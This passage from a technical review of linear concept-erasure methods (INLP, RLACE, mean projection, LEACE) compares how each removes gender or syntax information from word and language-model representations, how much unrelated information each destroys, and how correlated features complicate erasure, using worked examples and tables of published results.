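A short calculation shows why this changes the data least. Suppose an eraser moves each point along δ by some linear score u·(x − μ). It makes the class means equal only if u·δ = 1. The average squared change is the squared length of δ times the variance of the score, so the best u is the one that minimizes this variance while satisfying u·δ = 1, which is a scaled version of Σ⁻¹δ. Mean projection uses a multiple of δ as u, which usually gives a larger variance. The best u doesn't depend on how we measure the length of δ, so the same eraser is optimal for every distance that comes from an inner product. Belrose and colleagues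 prove that no other linear map does better, including maps that move points in other directions.

Such a projection is called oblique because it moves points at a slant to the plane they land on. In the example with variances 1 and 9, LEACE sends the point (2, 1) to (0.1, −0.9). The table compares the edits for that example.

| Edit | Points move along | Points land on | Average squared change | Best accuracy afterwards |
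|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round of INLP | (9, 1) | 9x₁ + x₂ = 0 | 2.3 | 61.6% |
| Two rounds of INLP | (9, 1), then (1, −9) | (0, 0) | 12 | 50% |
| Mean projection | (1, 1) | x₁ + x₂ = 0 | 7 | 50% |
| LEACE | (1, 1) | 9x₁ + x₂ = 0 | 3.8 | 50% |

LEACE and the first round of INLP put the points on the same line, but only LEACE erases the concept, because it moves them there along the difference between the class means.

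Belrose and colleagues give an example in which an oblique projection changes the data less than an orthogonal one. Let the first feature x₁ and the label z each be 1 or −1 at random, independently of each other, and let the second feature be x₂ = x₁ + z. An orthogonal projection erases the label by setting x₂ to 0, which makes an average squared change of 2. LEACE's oblique projection replaces x₂ with x₁, the part of x₂ that can be reconstructed from the other feature without the label, which makes an average squared change of only 1.

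Unlike orthogonal projections, oblique projections can make vectors longer. In the example with variances 1 and 9, LEACE sends (1, −1) to (0.2, −1.8), which is 28% longer. When Belrose and colleagues first applied LEACE to every layer of language models, this growth made the vectors in some models diverge. They fixed this by mixing LEACE with the orthogonal projection whenever LEACE would increase the total variance. The mixture still guards the concept because both matrices send δ to zero.

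A linear classifier retrained afterwards without regularisation makes the same predictions whether LEACE or mean projection was used. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, prove this for any two projections with the same nullspace, provided the loss has a unique minimum. An invertible linear map converts the output of one projection into that of the other, so the new classifier can adjust its weights to compensate. The choice of projection does matter when the later layers stay fixed, or when the retraining penalises large weights.

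### Does a high count mean a high-dimensional concept?

As the eigenvalue count shows, the number of rounds INLP takes depends on how the variance of the whole dataset is distributed, and most of that variance may have nothing to do with gender. It is therefore a mistake to read the number of rounds as the dimension of a gender subspace, as Ravfogel and colleagues did in 2020. In the example with variances 1 and 9, lowering the noise in the second coordinate until both variances are 1 reduces the number of rounds from two to one, although the class means stay the same.

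Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, prove a similar point without changing the information in the data. Let S and N be independent normal variables with variance 1, and let the label be the sign of S. If the representation is (S, N), least-squares INLP deletes the first coordinate and stops after one round. If the representation is instead (S + aN, N) for some nonzero a, only the coordinates have changed, since subtracting a times the second coordinate from the first recovers S. Deleting the first coordinate still erases the label, but INLP now takes two rounds and deletes everything. They show that this happens for every nonzero a, however small, and for every finite penalty on the weights.

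They also simulated INLP on a concept that depends on two directions in an eight-dimensional space, deleting one direction per round. INLP took two rounds when the coordinates were uncorrelated and had equal variance, but it took all eight after each of 200 random changes of coordinates that stretched some directions more than others. When INLP used the data's covariance to define which directions are perpendicular, it always took two rounds, for the same reason that LEACE needs only one step after whitening.

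A slight change of coordinates may not affect the number of rounds when the stopping rule is based on scores. In a version of the experiment with 4,000 examples in four dimensions, a change with a = 0.25 left the count at one round in all 20 runs, while every run with a between 0.5 and 2 took at least two. At a = 1 the average was 5.75 rounds. Each round fitted two directions, so these runs fitted an average of 11.5 directions in a four-dimensional space. The total could exceed four because the program multiplied the projections together without making the directions perpendicular, so later rounds could return to directions used earlier.

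Even in fixed coordinates, INLP's count depends on the geometry of everything else in the representation as well as the concept's. One could defend the count by arguing that a network's own coordinates are not arbitrary, since the training penalty on large weights, for example, treats them differently from a stretched version. Jin and colleagues accept that the count is a valid result for a stated procedure in stated coordinates, and that steering a model along the directions found can provide separate evidence.

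Three different numbers are relevant here. The sufficient dimension is the smallest number of linear coordinates that contain all the information about the label. The guarding rank is the smallest number of dimensions that an eraser must delete to achieve linear guardedness. The third is the number of rounds INLP takes, assuming here that it uses least-squares probes and runs until guardedness is exact.

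| Example | Sufficient dimension | Guarding rank | INLP rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| (S, N), label is the sign of S | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (S + N, N), label is the sign of S | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Two normal classes with variances 1 and 9 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Four clusters, label is the sign of x₁x₂ | 2 | 0 | 0 |

INLP's count can be higher than the number of dimensions that contain the concept, as in the second and third rows, or lower, as in the last row. The guarding rank doesn't measure the concept's dimension either, since it is 0 for the four clusters even though predicting their labels requires both coordinates.

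## What unrelated information is lost?

INLP usually deletes many more directions than RLACE, so it can remove more unrelated information. The amount lost depends on what else those directions encoded, and the effect on a model also depends on whether its later layers can adapt to the edited vectors.

### The distance bound

In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues proved that a single round of INLP changes the distance between any two vectors x and x′ by at most |w·x − w·x′|, where w is the deleted direction, scaled to length 1. This bound is the difference between the two vectors' scores along w. When w is a gender direction, two words with the same gender score therefore stay exactly as far apart as before.

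The bound follows from Pythagoras' theorem. Call the difference in scores g, the distance before the projection d, and the distance afterwards d′. Then d² = d′² + g², which gives

d − d′ = g² / (d + d′).

Projection reduces the distance d between two points by at most |g|, the difference between their scores, because d is at least |g|. In the earlier example with w = (0.6, 0.8), the points (2, 1) and (5, 0) have scores of 2 and 3, so the distance between them can fall by at most 1. It falls from 3.16 to 3.

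Ravfogel and colleagues' proof limits how far a round of projection can move two vectors relative to each other. It uses only the length of w, so the same bound holds for a direction chosen at random. The proof therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that the projection affects only the parts of the vectors that encode the protected attribute. If w also happens to separate medical words from legal ones, the distances between those two groups shrink too.

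The bound also weakens as the rounds add up. Suppose the difference between two 300-dimensional vectors is spread evenly over 100 deleted directions and 200 others. Each round's bound is about 6% of the original distance, so the bounds for 100 rounds add up to 577%, which is uninformative because the distance can't shrink by more than 100%. Because INLP's directions are perpendicular, a better bound for the whole run is the length of the part of the difference that lies in the removed subspace, here 58% of the original distance. The distance actually shrinks by 18%. If the difference lies entirely in the removed subspace, the two vectors become identical.

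The bound also doesn't cover cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors and is the usual way to compare word vectors. The points (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Deleting the first coordinate moves them to (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are still a distance of 2 apart, but their cosine similarity is now −1.

### Neighbours of words

To check whether INLP removes unrelated information, Ravfogel and colleagues listed the three nearest neighbours of 40 random words before and after 35 rounds of INLP on GloVe vectors. They judged the changes harmless. Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the test with mean projection and found that it replaced 8 of the 120 neighbours, while INLP had replaced 43. RLACE seems to replace about as small a share as mean projection when it removes one dimension. Ravfogel and colleagues published a list of 15 random words in 2022,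 in which RLACE replaced 3 of the 45 neighbours.

The count of 43 measures how much INLP rearranged the space, and only part of that is damage, because a new neighbour is not necessarily worse than the one it replaced. After INLP, "order" gained "ordered" in place of "purchase", and "couch" gained "couches" and "loveseat" in place of "sitting" and "bed". Several other new neighbours are misspellings, such as "vunerable" for "vulnerable". But some changes look like losses. For example, "perpetual" lost "eternal" and "continual" and gained "datejust", the name of a watch.

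The neighbours of first names changed much more, with INLP replacing 56 of 66 and mean projection replacing 24. Before INLP, the nearest neighbours of "robert" were "richard", "william" and "james". Afterwards they included "pattinson", and the nearest neighbours of "sophia" were "hagia", "antipolis" and "topkapi". Some change is intended, since gender is a large part of what "robert" and "richard" share. But they are also both first names, and INLP seems to have weakened that similarity too. Mean projection's 24 new neighbours included 14 first names, while INLP's 56 included 10 ordinary names.

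### Why similarity scores rose

SimLex-999 is a set of 999 word pairs that people have rated for similarity. A set of word vectors scores well if the cosine similarities of the pairs correlate with the ratings. Ravfogel and colleagues found in 2020 that 35 rounds of INLP raised this correlation from 0.373 to 0.489. Scores on three other tests of this kind rose by between 0.044 and 0.104.

The result surprised them because a projection can only remove information. They suggested that many word vectors have a large gender component that has little to do with how people judge similarity, so removing it helps. Haghighatkhah and colleagues noticed that the score rose mainly between rounds 8 and 14, when a classifier could hardly detect gender. They tested the explanation by removing random directions, with 500 runs of each version.

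| Removed from the word vectors | SimLex-999 correlation |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.373 |
| One mean projection | 0.373 or 0.385 |
| 35 random directions | 0.447 |
| One mean projection, then 34 random directions | 0.478 |
| 8 rounds of INLP, then 27 random directions | 0.486 |
| 35 rounds of INLP | 0.489 |

Haghighatkhah and colleagues give two values for mean projection alone, 0.373 in their summary table and 0.385 in the text. The value in the table may be the score of the original vectors, copied by mistake. Either way, erasing gender with one projection barely changes the score, and most of the increase comes from removing random directions. They conclude that the gain comes from lowering the dimension rather than from removing gender.

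Removing random directions alone does not quite account for the increase. It gave a score of 0.447, with a 95% interval of 0.43 to 0.46, so a mean projection beforehand added about 0.03. The comparison with INLP may also be uneven, because INLP's 35 rounds may have removed more than 35 dimensions. Haghighatkhah and colleagues also weighted the random directions towards those in which the word vectors vary most, so the experiment shows that removing high-variance directions raises the score. Removing directions chosen uniformly might not.

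RLACE had almost no effect on this test. Removing one dimension changed the correlation from 0.399 to 0.392, and one round of INLP changed it to 0.395. (The 2022 paper uses a different correlation coefficient, so its starting value differs.)

The vectors can lose information and still score higher on SimLex-999. The benchmark only tests how well they capture word similarity, so deleting information that is irrelevant to similarity can improve the score while making the vectors worse for other purposes.

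### Accuracy on a main task

Predicting professions from biographies is a more practical test. In the RLACE paper, Ravfogel and colleagues reduced BERT's vectors to 300 dimensions, erased gender from them, and retrained the linear layer that predicts the profession. Always guessing the most common profession would score 30%.

| Erasure | Profession accuracy, BERT not fine-tuned | Profession accuracy, BERT fine-tuned on professions |
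|---|---|---|
| None | 79.14% | 85.12% |
| RLACE, 1 dimension | 78.86% | 85.09% |
| RLACE, 100 dimensions | 77.28% | 85.04% |
| INLP, 1 dimension | 79.09% | 85.12% |
| INLP, 100 dimensions | 71.94% | 84.98% |

In the model without fine-tuning, erasing gender lowered the accuracy of profession prediction by 0.28 percentage points with RLACE and 7.2 points with INLP. The number of dimensions removed explains only part of this difference, because RLACE lost just 1.86 points when it removed 100 dimensions, as INLP did. Of RLACE's 100 directions, 99 can be arbitrary, whereas INLP's later directions all help to predict gender. Some probably help to predict professions too, since gender and profession are correlated in these biographies.

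Fine-tuning almost eliminated the loss. A linear classifier for 28 professions uses at most 28 directions. Fine-tuning probably separates the professions so clearly along these directions that a classifier still works after losing part of the signal.

The 2020 INLP paper reports changes of a similar size. Accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2% with BERT vectors after 300 classifiers, and from 78.1% to 73.0% with FastText vectors after 150. With word counts, it rose from 78.2% to 80.1% after 100 classifiers. Haghighatkhah and colleagues compared INLP with 28 mean projections, one per profession. Main-task accuracy with BERT vectors was similar despite the tenfold difference in the number of directions, at 75.2% for the mean projections and 74.7% for 300 rounds of INLP.

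Belrose and colleagues compare LEACE with RLACE and INLP on BERT vectors but report profession accuracy only for LEACE. That accuracy fell by about one to two points, from 79.3% to 77.3% with a classifier fitted to the projected vectors and to 78.1% after a further refit.

This seems more than the 0.28 points lost with RLACE, but the experiments are not directly comparable. Because RLACE deletes nearly the same direction as LEACE, Holstege and colleagues' theorem on retrained classifiers implies that any real difference must come from the classifiers, the regularisation or the reduction to 300 dimensions, not from LEACE removing more information.

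Main-task accuracy can also stay high when much information is lost, because a task with few classes needs few dimensions. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, an orthogonal projection that kept only 75 of 300 dimensions lowered main-task accuracy from 75.8% to 73.8% (chance is 33.3%). LEACE kept 299 dimensions and scored 75.7%. The projection might have lowered accuracy far more on other tasks.

A more direct approach is to measure how much an edit changes specific properties other than the target. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) measures this with a selectivity score, where 1 means the other properties are unaffected. INLP scored 0.779 after removing 8 dimensions, and RLACE scored 0.778 after removing 33. Selectivity fell for both methods once they removed enough dimensions, so RLACE's advantage depends on removing few.

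### Erasing syntax from BERT

Elazar and colleagues' amnesic probing tests whether a model relies on a property by erasing it and checking whether the model's predictions get worse. Losing unrelated information is a particular problem for this test because that loss can also make predictions worse. Elazar and colleagues therefore introduced a random-projection control, which removes the same number of randomly chosen directions. If the model relies on the property, erasing it should hurt predictions more than the control does.

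Dobrzeniecka and colleagues applied this control to INLP, mean projection and LEACE in their 2025 experiments on three grammatical properties. They measured how often BERT's original output layer still predicted the right word. In the version shown here, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before erasure was 94.12%.

| | Dependency relation | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
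|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.74% | 14.60% | 72.95% |
| Random control for INLP (779, 765 and 240 directions) | 4.67% | 4.86% | 90.21% |
| Mean projection | 79.49% | 65.39% | 86.87% |
| Random control for mean projection (41, 45 and 12) | 93.98% | 93.85% | 94.05% |
| LEACE | 86.82% | 70.96% | 90.18% |
| Random control for LEACE (41, 45 and 12) | 93.71% | 94.01% | 93.95% |

INLP failed the control for two of the three properties because random removal did more damage than INLP did. Elazar and colleagues had reported that INLP passed for all three. Mean projection and LEACE passed for all three. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that their INLP results cannot link the two properties that INLP failed on to the model's behaviour, but that their mean projection and LEACE results can.

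The failures are weaker evidence about INLP's directions than they seem, because the control removed more dimensions than INLP did. Many of INLP's directions overlap, while random directions are almost never redundant. BERT's vectors have 768 coordinates, so 779 random directions span the whole space, and removing them leaves only the zero vector. The output layer then predicts the same word every time. Consistent with this, accuracy was 4.67% both here and in the version with masked words, where one control removed 900 directions.

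INLP lowered the rank of the test data from 739 to 110 for dependency relations and to 122 for fine parts of speech. A fair control would have removed about as many dimensions. But whatever the control shows, an edit that deletes over 80% of the dimensions can hardly isolate the effect of syntax.

Even when a method passes the control, part of the drop in accuracy can come from something other than missing syntax. Mean projection and LEACE should remove the same linear information, but for dependency relations, accuracy was seven points lower after mean projection than after LEACE. At least those seven points are a side effect of how mean projection moves the vectors, because the output layer was fixed and could not adapt.

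In a further test, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues added the correct grammatical labels back to the edited vectors and measured word prediction again. If only the labels were missing, accuracy should recover.

| Accuracy with the correct labels added | Dependency relation | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| After INLP | 87.06% | 92.23% | 96.56% |
| After mean projection | 96.75% | 96.81% | 96.80% |
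| After LEACE | 96.58% | 96.83% | 96.79% |

Recovery was nearly identical for coarse parts of speech, but INLP fell almost ten points short for dependency relations. That gap reflects other information that INLP had removed. Something besides the labels also contributed to the recovery, since most of these scores exceed the unedited model's 94.12%. The researchers presumably also trained a new output layer on the edited vectors, which would compensate for changes that the original layer could not. The test is therefore better for comparing methods than for measuring how much of the original drop was due to syntax.

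The choice of erasure method can change the conclusion about the model. When Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech from one layer of BERT at a time, 20 rounds of INLP lowered the rank by 360, while LEACE lowered it by 17. Erasure had its largest effect on word prediction at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE. A researcher who used only INLP would have placed the model's reliance on parts of speech five layers earlier than one who used only LEACE.

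### What a random-projection control can show

Removing any direction may do some harm, so a targeted removal should be compared with a random removal of the same size rather than with an unedited model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains this harm by superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so features share directions. If the random removal does equal harm, the experiment gives no reason to think that the concept matters, but if it does much less, the number of deleted dimensions cannot explain the harm from the targeted removal.

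But some directions hold more of the representation than others. In a space of 5,120 dimensions, as in that paper, a random direction holds on average 1/5,120 of a vector's squared length, or about 0.02%. A direction found by a classifier or a difference of means usually holds much more. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) measured this for a learned direction in five sets of representations. The learned direction held between 1.63% and 4.82% of the variance, while the average random direction held between 0.049% and 0.259%. In every set, the learned direction held at least six times as much variance as the average random direction, and more than any of the 500 random directions.

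The same problem affects the BERT experiments. Removing 41 random directions left the vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to the originals, compared with 0.83 for mean projection. Mean projection may have hurt word prediction more because its directions encode syntax, or because removing them changes the vectors more. The random control cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also cannot show that the deleted directions encode only syntax, since removing a direction that encodes both syntax and word meaning would also do more harm than removing a random one.

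Other comparisons can help identify what causes the effect. Haghighatkhah and colleagues weight their random removal towards high-variance directions, which brings it closer to a targeted removal. One could also draw random directions until they hold as much of the representation as the targeted subspace, a control that *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* mentions but does not run. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* fits a direction to shuffled labels. Removing that direction left the probe's performance largely unchanged, so fitting and removing a direction was not enough to cause the effect.

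A single random subspace may also be unusually harmful or harmless. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* uses one random subspace with three training runs, which measures variation between runs but not between subspaces. Haghighatkhah and colleagues avoid this problem by using 500 runs, and Belrose and colleagues avoid it by drawing a new subspace for every batch of data.

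Finally, removing a random direction as a control may leave one measurement unchanged but still change others. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed a direction from all 80 layers of a language model to suppress a behaviour it calls derailing. In two sets of 50 responses, derailing fell from 21 to 9 and from 23 to 5. Removing a random direction left the counts nearly the same, at 19 and 23, but changed the text of 42 responses in the first set and 44 in the second. These changes need not be harmful, since one different word early in a response can alter everything after it.

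### Larger language models

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech from the input to every layer of seven language models. They say that INLP cannot be used this way because the accumulated damage turns the output into gibberish. They compared LEACE with spectral attribute removal, which deletes the same subspace by orthogonal projection. The table gives the prediction loss for four of the models in bits per byte (lower is better).

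| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Random control | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 3.20 |
| Spectral attribute removal | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 4.69 |
| Prediction from token frequencies alone | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Random removal had almost no effect on the larger models. LEACE and spectral attribute removal erase the same linear information, so the gap between them measures collateral damage. Belrose and colleagues note that if they had used only spectral attribute removal, the orthogonal method, they would have overestimated how much the models rely on parts of speech. Part of the gap may come from the average vector, which LEACE preserves and their version of spectral attribute removal does not.

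LEACE probably also did damage beyond removing part-of-speech information. After erasure, Pythia 12B did worse than a predictor that uses only token frequencies. Losing part-of-speech information alone should not make a model do that badly. A more likely reason is that the edits gave later layers inputs unlike any they received in training.

Work on newer models has mostly measured how well erasure removes the target information. Cho and colleagues report only how well a probe could still recognise correct answers. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) also compares INLP and LEACE with random projections, averaging the results over three language models and seven targets. Removing 20 dimensions with INLP lowered a new probe's balanced accuracy from 0.893 to 0.669, while removing 20 random dimensions lowered it only to 0.891. Removing one dimension with LEACE lowered it to 0.663,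 and removing one random dimension did not change it. INLP and LEACE therefore remove the target much more effectively than random projections do, but the researchers did not measure unrelated losses or generate text after the erasure.

The broadest recent test of whether erasure harms other abilities applied LEACE to text-embedding models, which turn whole documents into vectors. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) erased the source or language of documents from ten such models, so that searches and clusters would depend on content. In one multilingual search task, the share of documents whose counterpart ranked first rose from 0.18 to 0.83. They found no loss of performance when they applied the erasers to unrelated data from a standard benchmark. However, LEACE has to delete only one or two directions when there are two or three sources or languages, so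 the result is weak evidence that removing dozens of directions would also be harmless.

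## What happens when the concept is correlated with something worth keeping?

If most nurses in a dataset are women, features that encode nursing also help to predict gender. To linearly guard gender, an eraser has to change those features, even though they describe a profession, so that a linear classifier can't use them to predict gender. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that INLP does further damage, because its probes use correlated features even when these don't improve accuracy.

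Kumar and colleagues judge erasure by a causal standard, under which a good eraser removes only the features that change when the concept in the input changes. INLP, RLACE and LEACE remove whatever linearly predicts the concept's label, including features that are merely correlated with the concept. The two standards can agree when the concept is unrelated to everything else in the data. Otherwise they conflict, as when profession is correlated with gender and a representation that keeps everything about a person's profession also keeps some information about their gender.

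### Why a probe uses features it does not need

The central lemma assumes that the encoder is frozen, the data are centred, and each representation splits into task coordinates and concept coordinates. It also assumes that the concept coordinates alone separate the concept's two classes perfectly, so a "clean" probe could ignore the task coordinates and still classify every example correctly.

A further assumption is that the task coordinates also separate the two classes among the clean probe's margin points, the few examples closest to its boundary. By the lemma, a maximum-margin probe, such as an SVM, then gives some weight to the task coordinates.

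Kumar and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a picture of profession and gender. In a numerical version of it, the first coordinate is positive for nurses and negative for surgeons, and the second is positive for women and negative for men.

| Person | Before erasure | After one round of INLP | Profession predicted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, nurse | (3, 4) | (0, 0) | Undecided |
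| Woman, nurse | (3, 9) | (−2.4, 1.8) | Surgeon |
| Woman, surgeon | (−3, 9) | (−6.24, 4.68) | Surgeon |
| Man, surgeon | (−3, −4) | (0, 0) | Undecided |
| Man, surgeon | (−3, −9) | (2.4, −1.8) | Nurse |
| Man, nurse | (3, −9) | (6.24, −4.68) | Nurse |

The clean gender probe has weights (0, 1). Its margin points, (3, 4) and (−3, −4), are each 4 from the boundary. Turning the probe by an angle θ towards the profession axis changes this distance to 4 cos θ + 3 sin θ. For a small θ, the cosine falls by about θ²/2 while the sine grows by about θ, so a slight turn widens the margin. At 10 degrees the distance is 4.46. The woman surgeon at (−3, 9) moves closer to the boundary, from 9 to 8.34, but she is still farther from it than the margin points are. The margin is widest, at 5, when the weights are (0.6, 0.8).

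The general proof follows the same steps. Tilting the clean probe slightly, while keeping the length of its weights fixed, moves every margin point away from the boundary before any other point gets too close. For concepts with a single coordinate, Kumar and colleagues also prove a converse, that the probe uses the task features only if they separate the margin points.

The lemma covers SVMs and unpenalized logistic regression on separable data, where logistic regression approaches the maximum-margin solution if training continues indefinitely. The proof doesn't apply directly when the classes overlap, as they often do in practice.

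### How the first projection mixes the features

Before erasure, a profession classifier based only on the sign of the first coordinate labels all six people correctly without using gender. After INLP deletes (0.6, 0.8), the same classifier labels the woman at (3, 9) a surgeon and the man at (3, −9) a nurse, although both had the same profession coordinate before the deletion. Apart from the two undecided cases, it now labels every woman a surgeon and every man a nurse.

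The theorem on INLP describes this in general. Write m for the task coordinates, c for the concept coordinates, and w = (wₘ, w_c) for the probe's weights, scaled to length 1. One projection replaces m with

m − (wₘ·m + w_c·c)wₘ.

If both parts of w are nonzero, the new task coordinates depend on c and the new concept coordinates depend on m. Kumar and colleagues call this mixing. If w_c were zero, the projection would damage the task coordinates and leave the concept untouched, though they consider this very unlikely.

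They also say that later rounds can't undo the mixing, because a projection has no inverse. But the lack of an inverse means only that the original vector can't be recovered, which would also be true after a perfect eraser. Later rounds still can't turn INLP's first projection into a perfect eraser, because that projection sends w to zero, where it stays. A perfect eraser would send w to (wₘ, 0), which isn't zero.

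The theorem shows that enough rounds of INLP can shrink every representation to zero. Each round shortens a vector if the new probe's direction is not a combination of earlier ones and the vector has a component along it. Removing random directions would do the same, so the result matters only if INLP runs for that many rounds. It does in the example, because a new probe can still identify the gender of five of the six people after the first round. The usual stopping rule therefore allows a second round, which moves all six representations to (0, 0).

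The variant of INLP that trains each probe within one main-task class avoids the problem in this example. All nurses have the same profession coordinate, so it can't help a probe trained only on nurses predict gender, and the probe learns the direction (0, 1). INLP then deletes only gender. Over the whole dataset, however, profession still predicts gender for four of the six people.

### Experiments with classifiers that ignore the concept

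To test the theory on real models, Kumar and colleagues trained each classifier on examples that all had the same concept label, such as tweets by women only, so that it could not have learned to use the concept. Erasing the concept should then not change the classifier's predictions. They froze the classifier and ran about 20 rounds of INLP on datasets with different values of κ, the share of examples on which the main-task label and the concept label agree. The labels are unrelated at κ = 0.5 and identical at κ = 1.

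The experiments used the language model RoBERTa for the real datasets and sums of GloVe word vectors for the synthetic one. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on every main task.

| Dataset | Main task | Concept | Main-task accuracy after INLP, κ = 0.5 | Main-task accuracy after INLP, higher κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic sentences | Does it contain number words? | Length | 50% | 50%, reached sooner as κ rises |
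| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | Does one sentence contradict the other? | Negation words | Above chance | 50% |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does the tweet mention another user? | Gender | Above chance | Below 60% |
| Twitter-AAE | Is the sentiment positive? | Race | Above chance | Below 60% |

The drops in accuracy on real data confirm that INLP can ruin a classifier that never relied on the concept. They are weaker evidence for the lemma, since any eraser that achieved linear guardedness might have caused them. Kumar and colleagues report that the clean MultiNLI representation had no separate feature for negation, and that the probe's accuracy rose with κ because it used the task features. If only a task feature predicts the concept, an eraser must delete that feature to make the class means equal.

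The synthetic result at κ = 0.5 needs another explanation, because the labels are unrelated there. The late probes may have fit chance patterns, or the positions of a few margin points may have tilted them. Training could also have affected the results on real data, where each probe was trained on only one pass through the dataset per round and may have been far from the best linear classifier.

The representations of the real datasets did not shrink to zero, although the theorem might suggest they would. Kumar and colleagues think this is because the encoder holds many features unrelated to the concept, which INLP does not remove. Main-task accuracy collapsed even though much of each vector remained.

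Some of the damage came from keeping the classifier frozen. Retraining its last layer after every round reduced the damage, but accuracy still dropped by more than 20% for κ above 0.8 on the three datasets tested.

Stopping INLP at the first loss of accuracy can also leave a classifier that relies on the concept the user meant to erase. In synthetic data where that concept was sentence length, Kumar and colleagues lengthened sentences without changing their number words and measured how much the predicted probability changed. At κ = 0.8, the classifier's accuracy first fell after six or seven rounds. By then, changing the length moved the probability by about 25 percentage points, or about 10 with retraining, although the original classifier had ignored length.

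The same results cast doubt on amnesic probing, which takes a drop in performance after erasure as evidence that a model uses the concept, because performance dropped in models that did not use it. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues replaced INLP with mean projection and LEACE, which do less damage but must still alter task features correlated with the concept. The random-projection control doesn't detect this.

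Kumar and colleagues propose a "spuriousness score" for real text, where it is hard to change only one concept. The score compares the classifier's accuracy with that of a clean classifier on examples that break the correlation, such as contradictions without negation words. A score of zero means the two are equally accurate on those examples.

### INLP's own test on tweets

Two years earlier, Ravfogel and colleagues had measured how correlation affects INLP. They trained a classifier to predict whether a tweet's sentiment was positive or negative, and used INLP to remove the distinction between African American English and Standard American English. Positive and negative tweets were equally common, as were the two dialects. The researchers varied only the mix of dialects within each sentiment, always giving the negative tweets the opposite mix from the positive ones.

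The "gap" in the table is the difference between the two dialects in how often the classifier recognises a tweet's true sentiment.

| Share of African American English in the positive class | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without INLP | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy with INLP | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Gap without INLP | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Gap with INLP | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

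At a share of 0.8, INLP lowered accuracy by 17 points, partly because the classifier could no longer use dialect as a shortcut. Someone who knew only the dialect could guess the sentiment correctly 80% of the time, which probably explains why accuracy without INLP rose from 0.76 to 0.84. Removing just the shortcut should bring accuracy back to about 0.76, a drop of eight points. The remaining nine points suggest that INLP also removed information about sentiment itself.

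This happened even though Ravfogel and colleagues trained each probe within one sentiment class and retrained the final layer. Tweets in one class still differ in how positive they are, and if this varies with dialect, a probe can use it to predict dialect. The smaller gap is also partly due to lower accuracy, because a classifier that guessed at random would have no gap.

### What carries over to RLACE and mean projection

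The lemma depends on margin points, which mean projection does not use. Suppose the dataset contains only the people at (3, 4), (−3, 9), (−3, −4) and (3, −9). Gender and profession are now unrelated. The margin points are the same, so an SVM still has weights (0.6, 0.8) and INLP would mix the two features. The women's average is (0, 6.5) and the men's is (0, −6.5), so mean projection deletes only the gender coordinate. RLACE does the same if it finds the best direction for k = 1.

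The effects of correlation are harder to avoid. Suppose a representation has one profession coordinate, 1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons, and one gender coordinate, 1 for women and −1 for men. Half the people are nurses, and women make up 90% of nurses and 10% of surgeons. The difference between the means for women and men points along (0.8, 1), so every method that makes the means equal has to delete this direction. What remains depends only on the profession coordinate minus 0.8 times the gender coordinate, which is 0.2 for a female nurse and 1.8 for a male nurse.

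| Edit | Woman, nurse: (1, 1) | Man, nurse: (1, −1) | Nurses' average first coordinate | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the gender coordinate only | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Mean projection | (0.12, −0.10) | (1.10, −0.88) | 0.22 | 1.78 |
| LEACE | (0.2, 0) | (1.8, 0) | 0.36 | 1.64 |
| SPLINCE (explained below) | (0.56, 0.44) | (5, 4) | 1 | 4.56 |

The first edit meets the causal standard but leaves the class means unequal. The other edits make the means equal by giving the common cases small values and the rare cases large ones. In this noiseless example, the sign of the first coordinate still reveals the profession. With noisier data, a classifier could easily misclassify a nurse with a score of 0.2.

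No eraser can keep profession fully readable and also guard gender under the accuracy definition. A linear classifier that always identifies the profession can also identify gender for 90% of these people, by predicting "woman" for nurses and "man" for surgeons. The two aims are compatible only under the loss definition. After all four edits in the table, a linear classifier can still reach 90% accuracy on gender, but after the last three, logistic regression can't achieve a lower loss than a constant prediction of 50%.

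One could instead fit mean projection on a sample in which the two labels are unrelated. In this example, it would then delete only the gender coordinate. That would satisfy Kumar and colleagues, but gender would remain linearly predictable in the original data.

Their other theorem, on adversarial training, doesn't apply to RLACE. In that setting, a linear layer is trained to improve a main-task classifier and worsen a gender classifier at the same time. Under certain conditions, a layer that still passes on gender leaves the gender classifier's accuracy unchanged and gives the main task a wider margin, so training favors that layer. RLACE's objective includes no main task, so it doesn't reward keeping the concept in this way.

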